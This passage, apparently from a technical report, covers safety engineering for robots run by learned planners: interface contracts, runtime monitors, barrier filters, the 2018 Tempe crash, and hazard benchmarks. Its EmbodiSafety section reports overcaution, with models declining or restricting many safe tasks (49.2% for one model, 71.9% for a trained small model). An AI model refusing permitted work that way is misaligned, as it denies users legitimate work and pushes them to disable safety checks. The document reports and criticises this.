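Of those 384 designs, 12 passed the tests for the derived requirement, and all 12 were safe when the fixed parts behaved as badly as their contracts allow. For the mission-only requirement, 112 designs passed, but 88 of them were unsafe under the same conditions.

The model's first choice under the mission-only brief was safe. The researchers asked it 20 more times. Three of those choices were unsafe, and they used the first of the three in further trials. Only 3 of the model's 21 choices were therefore unsafe, although 79% of the designs that passed were unsafe. An incomplete requirement doesn't always lead to a bad design. The table also includes a controller that the researchers wrote by hand, as a control, to follow the mission-only requirement literally.

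| Design | Ordinary episodes without a violation | Episodes without a violation at the hard setting | Closest approach to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen under the derived requirement | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| First mission-only choice | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.57 m |
| Unsafe mission-only choice | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Chosen from the description in words | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.22 m |
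| Hand-written to the mission-only letter | 0 of 30 | Not run | Contact in 29 episodes |

All the model's choices, including the unsafe one, passed the 30 ordinary episodes. But 30 clean episodes can't rule out a violation rate of 9% at 95% confidence. The researchers then searched for a harder setting in which every fixed part still kept its contract. In the one they found, the robot's position estimate was off by the largest permitted amount, perception reported the worker as further away than they were, and the worker crossed at 0.6 metres per second. The unsafe design broke the 0.40-metre clearance in 6 of 22 episodes in this setting, and it reached the dock every time. Because the researchers searched for a hard setting, 6 in 22 doesn't estimate the violation rate in ordinary operation.

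The design chosen under the derived requirement ran only four episodes at the hard setting. A design that failed as often as the unsafe one would complete four episodes without a failure 28% of the time, so four clean episodes are weak evidence of safety. The chosen design's closest approach of 1.42 metres is better evidence.

The ordinary-language description, which contained the same facts as the derived requirement, also produced a safe design. So with one design per brief, the study can't show that formulas work better than a complete written brief. Damera and colleagues accept that an engineer could list the neighbours' assumptions by hand. They favour the quotient because software computes the list and updates it whenever a neighbour's contract changes. That would be useful to an integrator who receives new versions of a planner every few months, even if the formulas had no other advantage.

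### Why unit tests with ideal neighbours miss the fault

The unsafe design passed all 482 scenarios of the mission-only test, which replaced perception, localisation and the drive with ideal mocks (simple stand-ins). The reported clearance was therefore always the true current clearance. When the real perception system reports 0.40 metres, the worker may have been only 0.10 metres away when the sensors took the measurement. At 1.5 metres per second, the worker closes that distance in 0.07 seconds.

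An ideal mock of localisation also makes no assumptions that a controller could violate. One test controller spins at 1.2 radians per second, faster than localisation assumes, and then holds still before the dock. It passed the mission-only test in every scenario because the mock gave the correct position however fast the robot turned. In the full simulation, the position estimate went wrong in all 9 episodes, and the robot stood 0.26 metres from the dock while the software reported a successful arrival. The derived requirement includes the turning limit, so it ruled this controller out in every scenario. It also caught a mistake in the study's own reference controller, which originally turned at 1.9 radians per second.

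More unit tests with ideal mocks would not have helped, because they only observe a controller in runs where all its neighbours behave ideally. Suppose one controller is safe and a second behaves identically in those runs but dangerously in others. Every such test gives both controllers the same result, whatever it measures and however often it runs. Damera and colleagues prove that a pair like this exists whenever there is a permitted run in which a neighbour behaves non-ideally and the mission fails without any fixed part breaking its contract.

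Engineers can fix much of this before integration if somebody has already written the contracts. They can set the mocks to the worst values in the neighbouring layers' contracts, as the researchers did when testing against the derived requirement. Those mocks delivered observations 0.40 seconds old and placed the worker 0.30 metres too far away. Engineers can also compare the controller's output with the neighbouring layers' assumptions, and they can check turning rate without running any neighbouring layer.

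Tests of a learned planner can have the same problem if they use an ideal mock, a controller that carries out every command exactly. The safety filter that stopped π0.5 from closing drawers shows how much can change when the layer below the planner doesn't behave that way. A better test would use a controller that strays by the full 0.10 metres and sometimes rejects a command.

Even with written contracts, engineers still need to run the assembled robot. When Damera and colleagues made perception the missing part instead, the language model's code passed its tests, but the first full simulation included a dropped laser scan, which no test scenario had covered. The researchers added that scenario, and the rewritten code then met the system requirement in all 30 episodes.

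### Contracts that are impossible, too strict or unmeasurable

A contract can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to implement, because the algebra deals with complete runs and ignores what information a component has at the time. For example, the localisation contract limits turning in the two seconds before every stop, but a controller turning at 1.2 radians per second has no information about whether a worker will force it to stop a second later. It can easily meet this contract by always staying below 0.8 radians per second. The researchers' software checks only that a requirement is consistent, so they wrote their reference controller by hand to show that the requirement could be met.

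For some systems, an algorithm can determine whether a contract can be met. In *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts*, Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues (2023) use reactive synthesis, which searches for a controller that satisfies a specification for every possible sequence of inputs. Their example robot moves between five regions and detects people with one sensor, and they warn that synthesis can become intractable as specifications grow. For linear systems, Ghasemi and colleagues can confirm that a controller exists by solving a convex optimisation problem. Neither method would work for a planner that takes camera images as input. The integrator can still build a simple planner that meets the contract on a few tasks, as Damera and colleagues did.

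The storeroom example can become impossible too. If the humanoid is 0.6 metres wide and must plan for 0.50 metres on each side, it needs an aisle 1.6 metres wide. A planner that keeps the contract cannot send the robot through a 1.4-metre aisle. If the contract contained only the safety limits, a robot that never moves would meet it. The warehouse contract avoids this with its 90-second deadline, and the braking example requires the car to keep making progress whenever traffic is clear.

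Contracts can also rule out safe designs. Damera and colleagues measured this on the 288 simplest designs in their menu, using an earlier version of the tests with 98 scenarios, and changed one neighbour's contract at a time.

| Neighbours' contracts | Safe designs | Meet the exact quotient | Meet the version the controller can observe | Meet the mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
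| Observations up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Observations up to 0.20 s old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position error at rest up to 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The exact quotient selected the correct number of designs in every case. Translating true clearance into reported clearance excluded safe designs because it adds the worst-case values of all the errors, as though they occurred together. When observations were 0.80 seconds old, the required reported clearance at full speed rose to 2.44 metres, and none of the 12 safe designs met the translated requirement. The mission-only column is the same in every row, including the last, where no design is safe.

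Narter and colleagues' algorithm has a similar difficulty, since it also has to remove variables that the missing part can't observe. For the kind of calculation that the quotient needs, it gave the exact answer in 35.3% of non-trivial random tests. In the other cases the answer was stricter than necessary, and they found no unsound result in 16,000 checks. Overly strict answers are acceptable for safety, but if no planner meets the computed contract, an integrator may not know whether the task is impossible or the contract is stricter than it needs to be.

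An integrator can at least use a strict contract to work out what to improve. In the warehouse formula, making observations 0.1 seconds fresher reduces the required clearance at full speed by 20 centimetres, the same as cutting the perception error from 0.30 to 0.10 metres. The integrator can then compare the cost of a faster sensor with that of a more accurate one. Ghasemi and colleagues automate such trade-offs for linear systems. Their algorithm adjusts the limits in each contract until every part's guarantees satisfy the others' assumptions.

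Quantities that nobody can measure are harder to deal with. Damera and colleagues knew the true clearance only because their simulator records where everyone is. Reported clearance can replace it if the 0.30-metre error bound is right, but that bound is a claim about a perception system in a particular building. The researchers set some of the other bounds just above the largest value they had seen. For instance, the worker's fastest limb movement was 1.385 metres per second, and the contract allows 1.5. A worker who lunges at 2 metres per second breaks the assumption, and the robot may not detect this in time. Trial runs before the main experiment led the researchers to change four of the bounds and revealed a fault in the perception system's camera projection. One revised bound guarantees an accurate heading only when the robot is at rest, because the error reached 0.229 radians while it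 turned on the spot.

The humanoid's 10-kilogram limit has the same weakness if the planner judges weight from a picture. An integrator could replace it with a checkable condition, such as lifting every object slowly until a force sensor in the wrist has weighed it. No checkable condition exists for the latent goals inside Helix 02, so the contract would have to apply lower down, to joint targets.

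### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

All the contracts so far require the guarantee to hold in every run. Nobody can prove that about a large learned model. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, attach two numbers to each contract instead: a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence c that the bound is correct. A proof gives p = 1, and simulated trials give something lower. When two parts work together, the numbers combine as

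p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂

Suppose a planner satisfies its contract in at least 99% of runs and the controller in at least 99.9%, each with 99.9% confidence. Together they satisfy both contracts in at least 98.9% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. The 98.9% bound holds even if the two parts tend to fail together, because it assumes the worst case, in which their failures never coincide and so affect as many runs as possible. The 99.8% confidence comes from multiplying the two confidences, which requires independent evidence, so an integrator can't calculate it this way if both figures come from the same trials.

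The main benefit is that engineers can mix proofs with tests. In a simulated emergency-braking system, Vin and colleagues combine three distance sensors by taking the median reading. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera's is never guaranteed. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the simulated conditions without any testing, so the team could run all its tests on the other 65%.

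After eight hours of simulation with the combined method, Vin and colleagues could claim that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. Testing the system as a single block for the same time gave a bound of 91.55%, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second case, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method gave a bound of 99.81% after eight hours and single-block testing gave 99.61%. The results depend on assumed inputs, including the sensor guarantees and a 99% figure for the brakes. They also apply only to the simulator, and the paper leaves the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

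Even the drone's figure is consistent with one failure in about 530 flights, far too many for performance level d. The true failure rates may be far lower than these bounds, but eight hours of simulation can't establish that. A probabilistic contract is therefore better suited to claims such as "the robot usually finishes the task" than to the limits that the controller's proof depends on. Those limits, such as a maximum turning rate, constrain only the planner's output, so a few lines of code between planner and controller can check every command against them. If the code blocks commands that break a limit, a planner that issues one such command every hundred runs will delay the robot, but the controller's tracking guarantee will still apply.

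## Monitors and fallback controllers between the two layers

Checking commands against fixed limits doesn't prevent collisions, because a safe speed depends on how much clear floor lies ahead. A runtime monitor therefore compares each command with the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and can block, alter or replace the command. If the monitor blocks a command, a fallback controller takes over. This is a simpler program that engineers have verified.

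### The Simplex design

Since the 1990s, engineers have combined a monitor and a fallback controller in a design called Simplex, used in aircraft as well as robots. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) credits the design to Lui Sha, who described it in a 2001 article. An unverified controller, which can be a learned planner, does the normal work. A verified fallback controller does the work less well but keeps the robot safe. A verified switch checks the robot's state at regular intervals and decides which of the two controls the robot, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the planner.

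The time between two checks is the decision period, Δ. The switch can't correct anything until its next check, so it has to look ahead. Phan, Yang and colleagues, in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a two-part condition. The planner may keep control only if

1. every state the robot could reach within the next Δ seconds is safe, and
2. every state it could be in after exactly Δ seconds is recoverable.

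A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can start there and keep the robot safe from then on. The states the robot could reach include those resulting from the worst commands the planner might issue, so the planner's inner workings don't matter.

The warehouse robot in Or's calculation drives at up to 1.2 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.45 metres to stop from top speed, ignoring sensing delay and safety margin. If the switch runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers at most 0.12 metres between checks, so the planner may keep control only if the robot has at least 0.57 metres clear ahead. At 0.60 metres the planner can continue, because at least 0.48 metres will remain at the next check, which is still enough to stop.

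Suppose the switch leaves the planner in control when the robot is 0.50 metres from the obstacle. By the next check 0.38 metres remain, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.47 metres per second even with full braking. The fallback controller works correctly, but its proof covers only states from which it can stop, and the robot had already left those states before the fallback took over.

Desai and colleagues look two periods ahead, because in their software the fallback may run up to one period after the switch selects it. Their rule is to switch to the fallback when

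Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe

Here s is the current state, the asterisk stands for any controller, and φ_safe is the set of safe states. For the warehouse robot, this raises the threshold to 0.69 metres. From any state in φ_safe, the fallback must also be able to keep the robot in φ_safe forever. φ_safe therefore has to exclude states in which the robot is 0.3 metres from a wall at full speed, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

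Desai and colleagues tested their software on a simulated drone that patrolled a city for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres. The fallback controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash the switch had selected the fallback, but the computer did not run it soon enough. They believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. That seems likely. The design had a safety proof, but the drone still crashed about once every three hours because the proof assumed timing that the computer did not meet.

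### Why wrapping each part separately is not enough

A robot may have several unverified parts, each with its own Simplex module. SOTER built support for combining these modules into a programming language for robots. A drone programmed in SOTER had separate modules for route planning, flight control and the battery. The battery module's fallback landed the drone when its charge might otherwise fall too low for a safe landing. Desai and colleagues prove that such modules keep all their separate guarantees when they run together, provided each is sound on its own and no two write to the same output.

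This theorem doesn't cover a fallback that works only if another module has also switched to its fallback. Phan and colleagues had described this problem a year earlier with a small simulated rover. The rover visits a list of targets and has no map. Its mission module picks the next target, and its navigation module drives there. When the battery runs low, the mission module's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. The switch triggers this when the battery level B satisfies

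B ≤ E_step + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε) E_out

The terms are the energy needed to drive for one more decision period, to turn around, to drive back over that stretch, and to return to the station. E_out is the energy the rover has used since it passed the station, and ε allows for errors in retracing its path.

The last term is correct only if the rover returns the way it came. The navigation module's fallback does this by following recorded positions in reverse, but its normal controller is unverified and might take a longer route. If only the mission module switches to its fallback, the rover heads for the correct destination but might run out of energy on the way. Phan and colleagues therefore make the navigation module switch whenever the mission module does.

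In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of charge and arrived with 0.07. The simulation assumed perfect sensing and movement, with ε set to zero. If the return trip had used 1% more energy, the rover would have been stranded.

A layered robot could have the same problem. Suppose the fallback for a humanoid's task planner is "go back to the charging dock", but a VLA still controls the legs. The new destination is safe, but nobody has verified how the VLA will get the robot there. SOTER leaves coordinated switching to future work.

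### Control barrier filters

A Simplex switch replaces the planner's command completely. A control barrier filter changes it only as much as necessary. The engineer first writes a function h of the robot's state x, so that the safe states are those with

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then accepts only commands for which

ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's:

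minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x))

For the warehouse robot, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed toward it, u the commanded acceleration and a the maximum braking. A suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2a)

Its rate of change is −v − vu/a. With α(h) = kh, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

The table uses a speed of 1.2 metres per second, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and k = 2 per second. The planner commands a constant speed, so u_planner = 0.

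| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 m | 0.85 m | +0.67 m/s² | Passes the command |
| 1.05 m | 0.60 m | 0 | Passes the command |
| 0.80 m | 0.35 m | −0.67 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 0.45 m | 0 | −1.60 m/s² | Brakes fully |

The filter starts to slow the robot at 1.05 metres, while the Simplex switch would let it drive at full speed to 0.57 metres and then brake hard. As long as h is not negative, the filter never commands more than 1.6 metres per second squared, which the robot can always achieve. Not every choice of h guarantees this. If h were simply the distance d, it would still be positive when the robot was 10 centimetres from the obstacle at full speed, where no command could prevent a collision.

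The result also depends on the value of a. If a heavy load reduces the true braking to 1.2 metres per second squared, a robot that begins full braking 0.45 metres from the obstacle hits it at 0.6 metres per second, even though the filter's calculation was correct for the value of a it used.

### Two filters on vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a barrier filter that can be added to an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the most critical obstacle. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth data give its position and shape. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's hand, and h is based on the distance between them. The filter's own calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command.

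Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated tabletop episodes with everyday objects as obstacles. When the arm's commands were restricted to movement without rotation, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.7% of episodes without AEGIS and 77.9% with it. Task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because the robot was less likely to knock objects over and bury its target. With rotation allowed, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 17.1% to 68.9%.

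The paper also contains a theorem that the hand will not hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. About 22% of the episodes in the better setting still included a collision. Sometimes the software picked the wrong object or got the obstacle's position wrong. To remove stray measurements, it also discards the 20% of depth points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can make the obstacle look smaller than it is. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

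AEGIS's collision avoidance rate also varies widely between scenarios. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports rates from 32% to 100% of episodes across eight scenarios from one group of tasks. An integrator whose workspace resembles the worst of these scenarios would learn little from the 77.9% average.

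On long tasks with rotation allowed, the filter reduced π0.5's success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues saw the filter push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, the same problem Huang and colleagues described in their drawer tests.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests what a monitor should do after it rejects a command. In the simulation, a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA, carries a conductive object past a charged battery. The object can short the battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, so the researchers counted an episode as hazardous if the object came within 20 millimetres of both. Their filter predicts the object's position three control steps ahead and rejects commands that would bring it too close.

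They compared four responses, with 192 episodes for each, and kept the rejection rule and its margin fixed. These results are for a rule that rejects a command only if the object would come near both terminals.

| Response to a rejected command | Task success | Hazardous episodes | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold position | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
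| Smallest change (barrier method) | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable option from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Retreating removed most of the hazard with little loss in task success. Holding was about as safe, but the robot usually failed its task, probably because it stayed near the terminals and kept receiving commands that the filter rejected. The smallest-change method left far more hazard than retreating did. It stays close to the planner's command, so the object tends to stay at the edge of the forbidden region.

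This doesn't show that barrier filters fail in general. Cao and colleagues used an approximate version without a formal guarantee, and its margin was the same 20 millimetres that defined a hazardous episode. An object at the edge of the forbidden region was therefore already at the hazard threshold. With a wider margin, lingering there might have been harmless.

### What the safety case must show about an untrusted planner

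A safety case that treats the planner as untrusted does not rely on the planner behaving well. An integrator could therefore use a planner with modest test results, or replace it, without rebuilding the whole argument. But the safety claim then depends entirely on the monitor and fallback, and the integrator needs evidence for four conditions.

The monitor's inputs must be correct within a known error. SOTER assumes a trusted state estimate, and its drone flew among fixed obstacles at known positions. Cao and colleagues measured how input errors affected a filter that kept the object away from each terminal separately. With exact geometry and the retreat response, 1.6% of episodes were still hazardous. Errors in the terminals' positions, with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres, raised this to 9.4%. Errors half that size in the object's estimated dimensions raised it to 12.0%. The dimension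 errors had a larger effect because underestimating the object makes every clearance look too large at once. A safety case therefore needs an error bound for the held object as well as for the obstacles around it.

Li and colleagues warn that even a correct intervention can be useless if it takes too long to calculate. The relevant figure is the longest delay from sensor to brakes, measured on the robot's own computer under full load. An average isn't enough, because SOTER's switch normally worked and the drone crashed when it didn't.

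The fallback must be available from every state in which the monitor leaves the planner in control. In the battery tests, the barrier method found no adequate correction in 9.0% of its interventions and held position instead. The integrator would have to show that holding is safe in all those states, which is not obvious for a humanoid mid-step. The integrator also needs limits on the planner's output, because the switch must be designed to handle the worst command that could arrive before its next check. The controller's caps on speed and torque can provide these limits.

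The monitor must not fail for the same reason as the planner. Suppose a planner issues a dangerous command once per thousand hours and the monitor misses one in a thousand of them. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once per million hours. But if a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a sensor fault that also makes the monitor miss them, one gets through every ten thousand hours. Improving the monitor's algorithm tenfold would barely change this rate.

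AEGIS builds its barrier from the same instruction and image that the VLA receives, plus depth data, some of which come from a second sensor behind the workspace. That sensor may reveal the obstacle's far side, but it can't help if the vision-language model has named the wrong object. For detecting people, a laser scanner wired to a separate safety controller is a better choice. It shares neither the planner's camera nor its computer, so a planner freeze can't stop it. The scanner should also have its own power supply, or at least a circuit that stops the robot safely if the shared supply fails.

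### Tempe, March 2018

An independent monitor protects people only if the integrator leaves it on. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The following account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

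The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. An interface contract should specify that rule.

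Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

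The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to let the system check the hazard or the human operator take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. It was designed not to brake at maximum force when braking could only soften a collision. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

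Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Braking at once at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour. That estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force, and the system's limit on how abruptly it could brake would have made the reduction much smaller.

Volvo simulated the disabled braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real chance of avoiding her was probably lower. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general result. A standard XC90 either missed a crash dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

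The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that disabling Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. In Simplex terms, the operator was the fallback controller, but nobody had shown that even an attentive person could reliably take over within a second and without a signal.

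Uber had disabled Volvo's warning and braking systems during automated driving because of a radar conflict. It later resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency, and kept Volvo's systems on. It also phased out the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

### The cost of needless interventions

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, even though its solution was dangerous. A monitor that checks 20 commands a second checks 72,000 an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe command in 10,000, it interrupts the robot about seven times an hour.

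How much an interruption hurts performance depends on the fallback. SOTER's drone flew a test route in 10 seconds under its fast, unverified controller, but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds when switching between that controller and the fallback, and 24 seconds under the fallback alone. In the battery tests, a monitor that reacted only to contact rejected 9.7% of commands, turning 17 successful episodes into failures and only two failures into successes. It did not reduce the hazard rate, because two thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact.

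A poorly fitting rule can also cause many needless interventions. Cao and colleagues ran the planner without a filter in one set of workspaces and counted the commands that each rule would have rejected at a margin of 40 millimetres. A rule against approaching either terminal would have rejected 41.9% of commands, compared with 3.7% for a rule against approaching both at once. Being near one terminal can't short the battery, so most of the extra rejections would have prevented nothing. Reducing the margin narrowed this gap, and when the researchers tuned each rule's margin separately, the two rules performed almost equally well.

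If false alarms stop a robot every few minutes, the integrator has a strong incentive to loosen the monitor or switch it off. The safety case should therefore include a false-alarm rate measured in the actual workplace, and any later change to the monitor's thresholds should require a review of the safety argument that relied on them.

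## Dangerous commands that a controller carries out correctly

A robot puts a cup in a microwave by reaching through the door, lowering the cup and opening its gripper. It can put a metal spoon in with almost the same motion. The spoon is lighter than the cup, so the arm stays even further inside its force and payload limits, and the distances would satisfy a barrier filter. The danger begins when somebody turns the microwave on and the metal sparks, and the arm may have stopped moving by then.

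Putting a metal spoon in a microwave is a semantic hazard, a danger that comes from what objects, people or instructions mean in context. The controller can't detect it, because a joint target doesn't include the information that the object is metal or that the box is a microwave. Stricter motion limits don't help, since any limit that kept the spoon out would also keep out a cup.

The interface contract could carry more information. If the planner sent the command as "place(spoon, microwave)" and labelled the spoon as metal, a small program between the layers could reject the combination. Somebody would still have to write that rule, and the label would have to come from a camera image or a list of known objects. Without such a check, only the planner can prevent the hazard, so the safety case depends on how well the planner recognises danger.

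### Safe and unsafe tasks with the same motion

A high success rate is poor evidence of safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that tabletop models with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes on SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulator records against safety rules. For example, a robot might put a coffee pot on the burner but hit another object on the way. A monitor could catch that collision, but hazards in which the motion itself is safe require a different kind of test.

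Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, built 51 simulated household tasks covering seven kinds of risk: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and harm to people. Each unsafe task has safe twins that use the same layout and skill. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stovetop in the unsafe one. A model can look safe just because it is clumsy, so if it fails to put the power bank on the stovetop, the researchers can check whether it can put it on the tray.

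Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no unsafe instructions, and compared early and late versions of each model. The late versions were better at the safe tasks and also completed more of the hazardous ones, which the researchers call "hazard amplification". Some increase was inevitable, because a model that can barely grasp an object can't do much harm with it. π0 ended with average success rates of 36% on the safe tasks and 33% on their unsafe twins. This small gap is more worrying than the increase, because it means the trained model carried out dangerous instructions almost as often as harmless ones.

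Counting only completed hazards also understates the problem. The researchers recorded a "commit" whenever the robot's hand or the object reached a position just short of the harmful event, even if the robot then dropped the object. π0 committed in 61% of unsafe episodes. On a task that involved inserting an object into a power outlet, the model NORA completed the hazard slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed far more often (62% against 46%). An integrator who compared only completed hazards would pick NORA as the safer model.

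The pattern also appeared on a real arm, a Franka Panda running π0. The tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials and ran each instruction 100 times. Across five types of task, the arm completed 46.0% of the safe versions and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. For handing something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, the rates were 89% and 82%.

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of refusal examples to the training data, in which the arm approaches the workspace and returns to its home position before committing. On the real arm, this cut hazardous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same at 47.4%. In simulation, π0's rate of hazardous completions fell from 33% to 4%, and the remaining failures were concentrated in twins that look and sound alike. These are good results, but the refusal examples and the tests came from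 the same kind of twin scene. They therefore show that a model can learn to refuse hazards its developers have thought of, but provide little evidence that it would refuse others.

### Recognising a risk and handling it

Refusal is often the wrong response. If someone asks the storeroom humanoid to carry a bucket of water past an open electrical cabinet, taking another route or closing the cabinet first would be more useful. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can make this kind of decision, using 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of two to eight images.

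For a single image, the model chooses whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, or proceed under stated constraints. For sequences, it can also choose to recover from a failure or call a person. It must also identify the risk and propose a next action that the robot could carry out. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which two leading models were still correct after each step.

| Model and test | Correct response | Risk also correct | Handling also correct |
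|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, single images | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single images | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sequences | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best final score on both tests. On single images, about a fifth of its answers that gave the right response and identified the right risk still failed on handling. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on handling was 27.1% in sequences that called for constraints. A planner can therefore explain correctly why a task is dangerous and still send the controller an action that doesn't remove the danger.

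The scoring of constraints is lenient, because an answer passes if it covers at least half of those in the reference answer. If the reference constraints are to keep a lid on the bucket and to keep the bucket away from the cabinet, an answer that includes only the lid would pass the constraint check. An automated judge also scored the risk and handling steps. GPT-5, the best of the five judges that Cui and colleagues compared, agreed with human experts on about 93% of answers, so a difference of one or two points between models means little.

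The leading models mostly err on the side of caution. Claude Opus 5.5 never told the robot to proceed with a task that it should have refused, but it restricted or declined 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out as requested. Further training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on examples from a 40,000-item safety set. On sequences, its final score rose from 7.6% to 24.6%, but its rate of needless restriction rose from 10.5% to 71.9%. It also became more likely to call a person when the robot could have recovered by itself. Like a monitor with too many false alarms, such a robot would give its users an incentive to disable the safety check.

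The images came from a video generator because real examples of accidents are rare and staging them is dangerous. The scores therefore measure the quality of a model's decisions about images and exclude the errors that a VLA or controller would add when carrying out those decisions.

### Google's tests of its own planner

Most of the evidence on Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that directed the watering-can task, comes from its developer, Google DeepMind. The company introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside the model in July 2026. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the surroundings.

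These abilities matter at the interface because a function call from ER 2 may be the last version of the command that names the object and the purpose. But neither announcement gives an ASIMOV-Agentic score. Both announcements and Google DeepMind's model card refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

An earlier benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of the approach. It uses images and videos of safe situations becoming unsafe, generated from reports of real injuries and the operating limits of robots. It tests whether models can identify dangers such as a box that may be too heavy to lift or hot coffee being given to a child.

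Google published results for two other safety tests. Utomo's post *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), written for a company that sells customer-service AI, copies the figures from Google's chart.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

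The 93.0% score is a large improvement over ER 1.6, but it still means about one wrong answer in 14. That is far too many for a protective stop, which is consistent with Google's warning against safety-critical use.

Google DeepMind designed ASIMOV-Agentic, built the model and ran these tests, so an integrator would want someone else to repeat them with the robot's actual tools and prompts. This may be possible, because Utomo reports that Google has released ASIMOV-Agentic as a public dataset.

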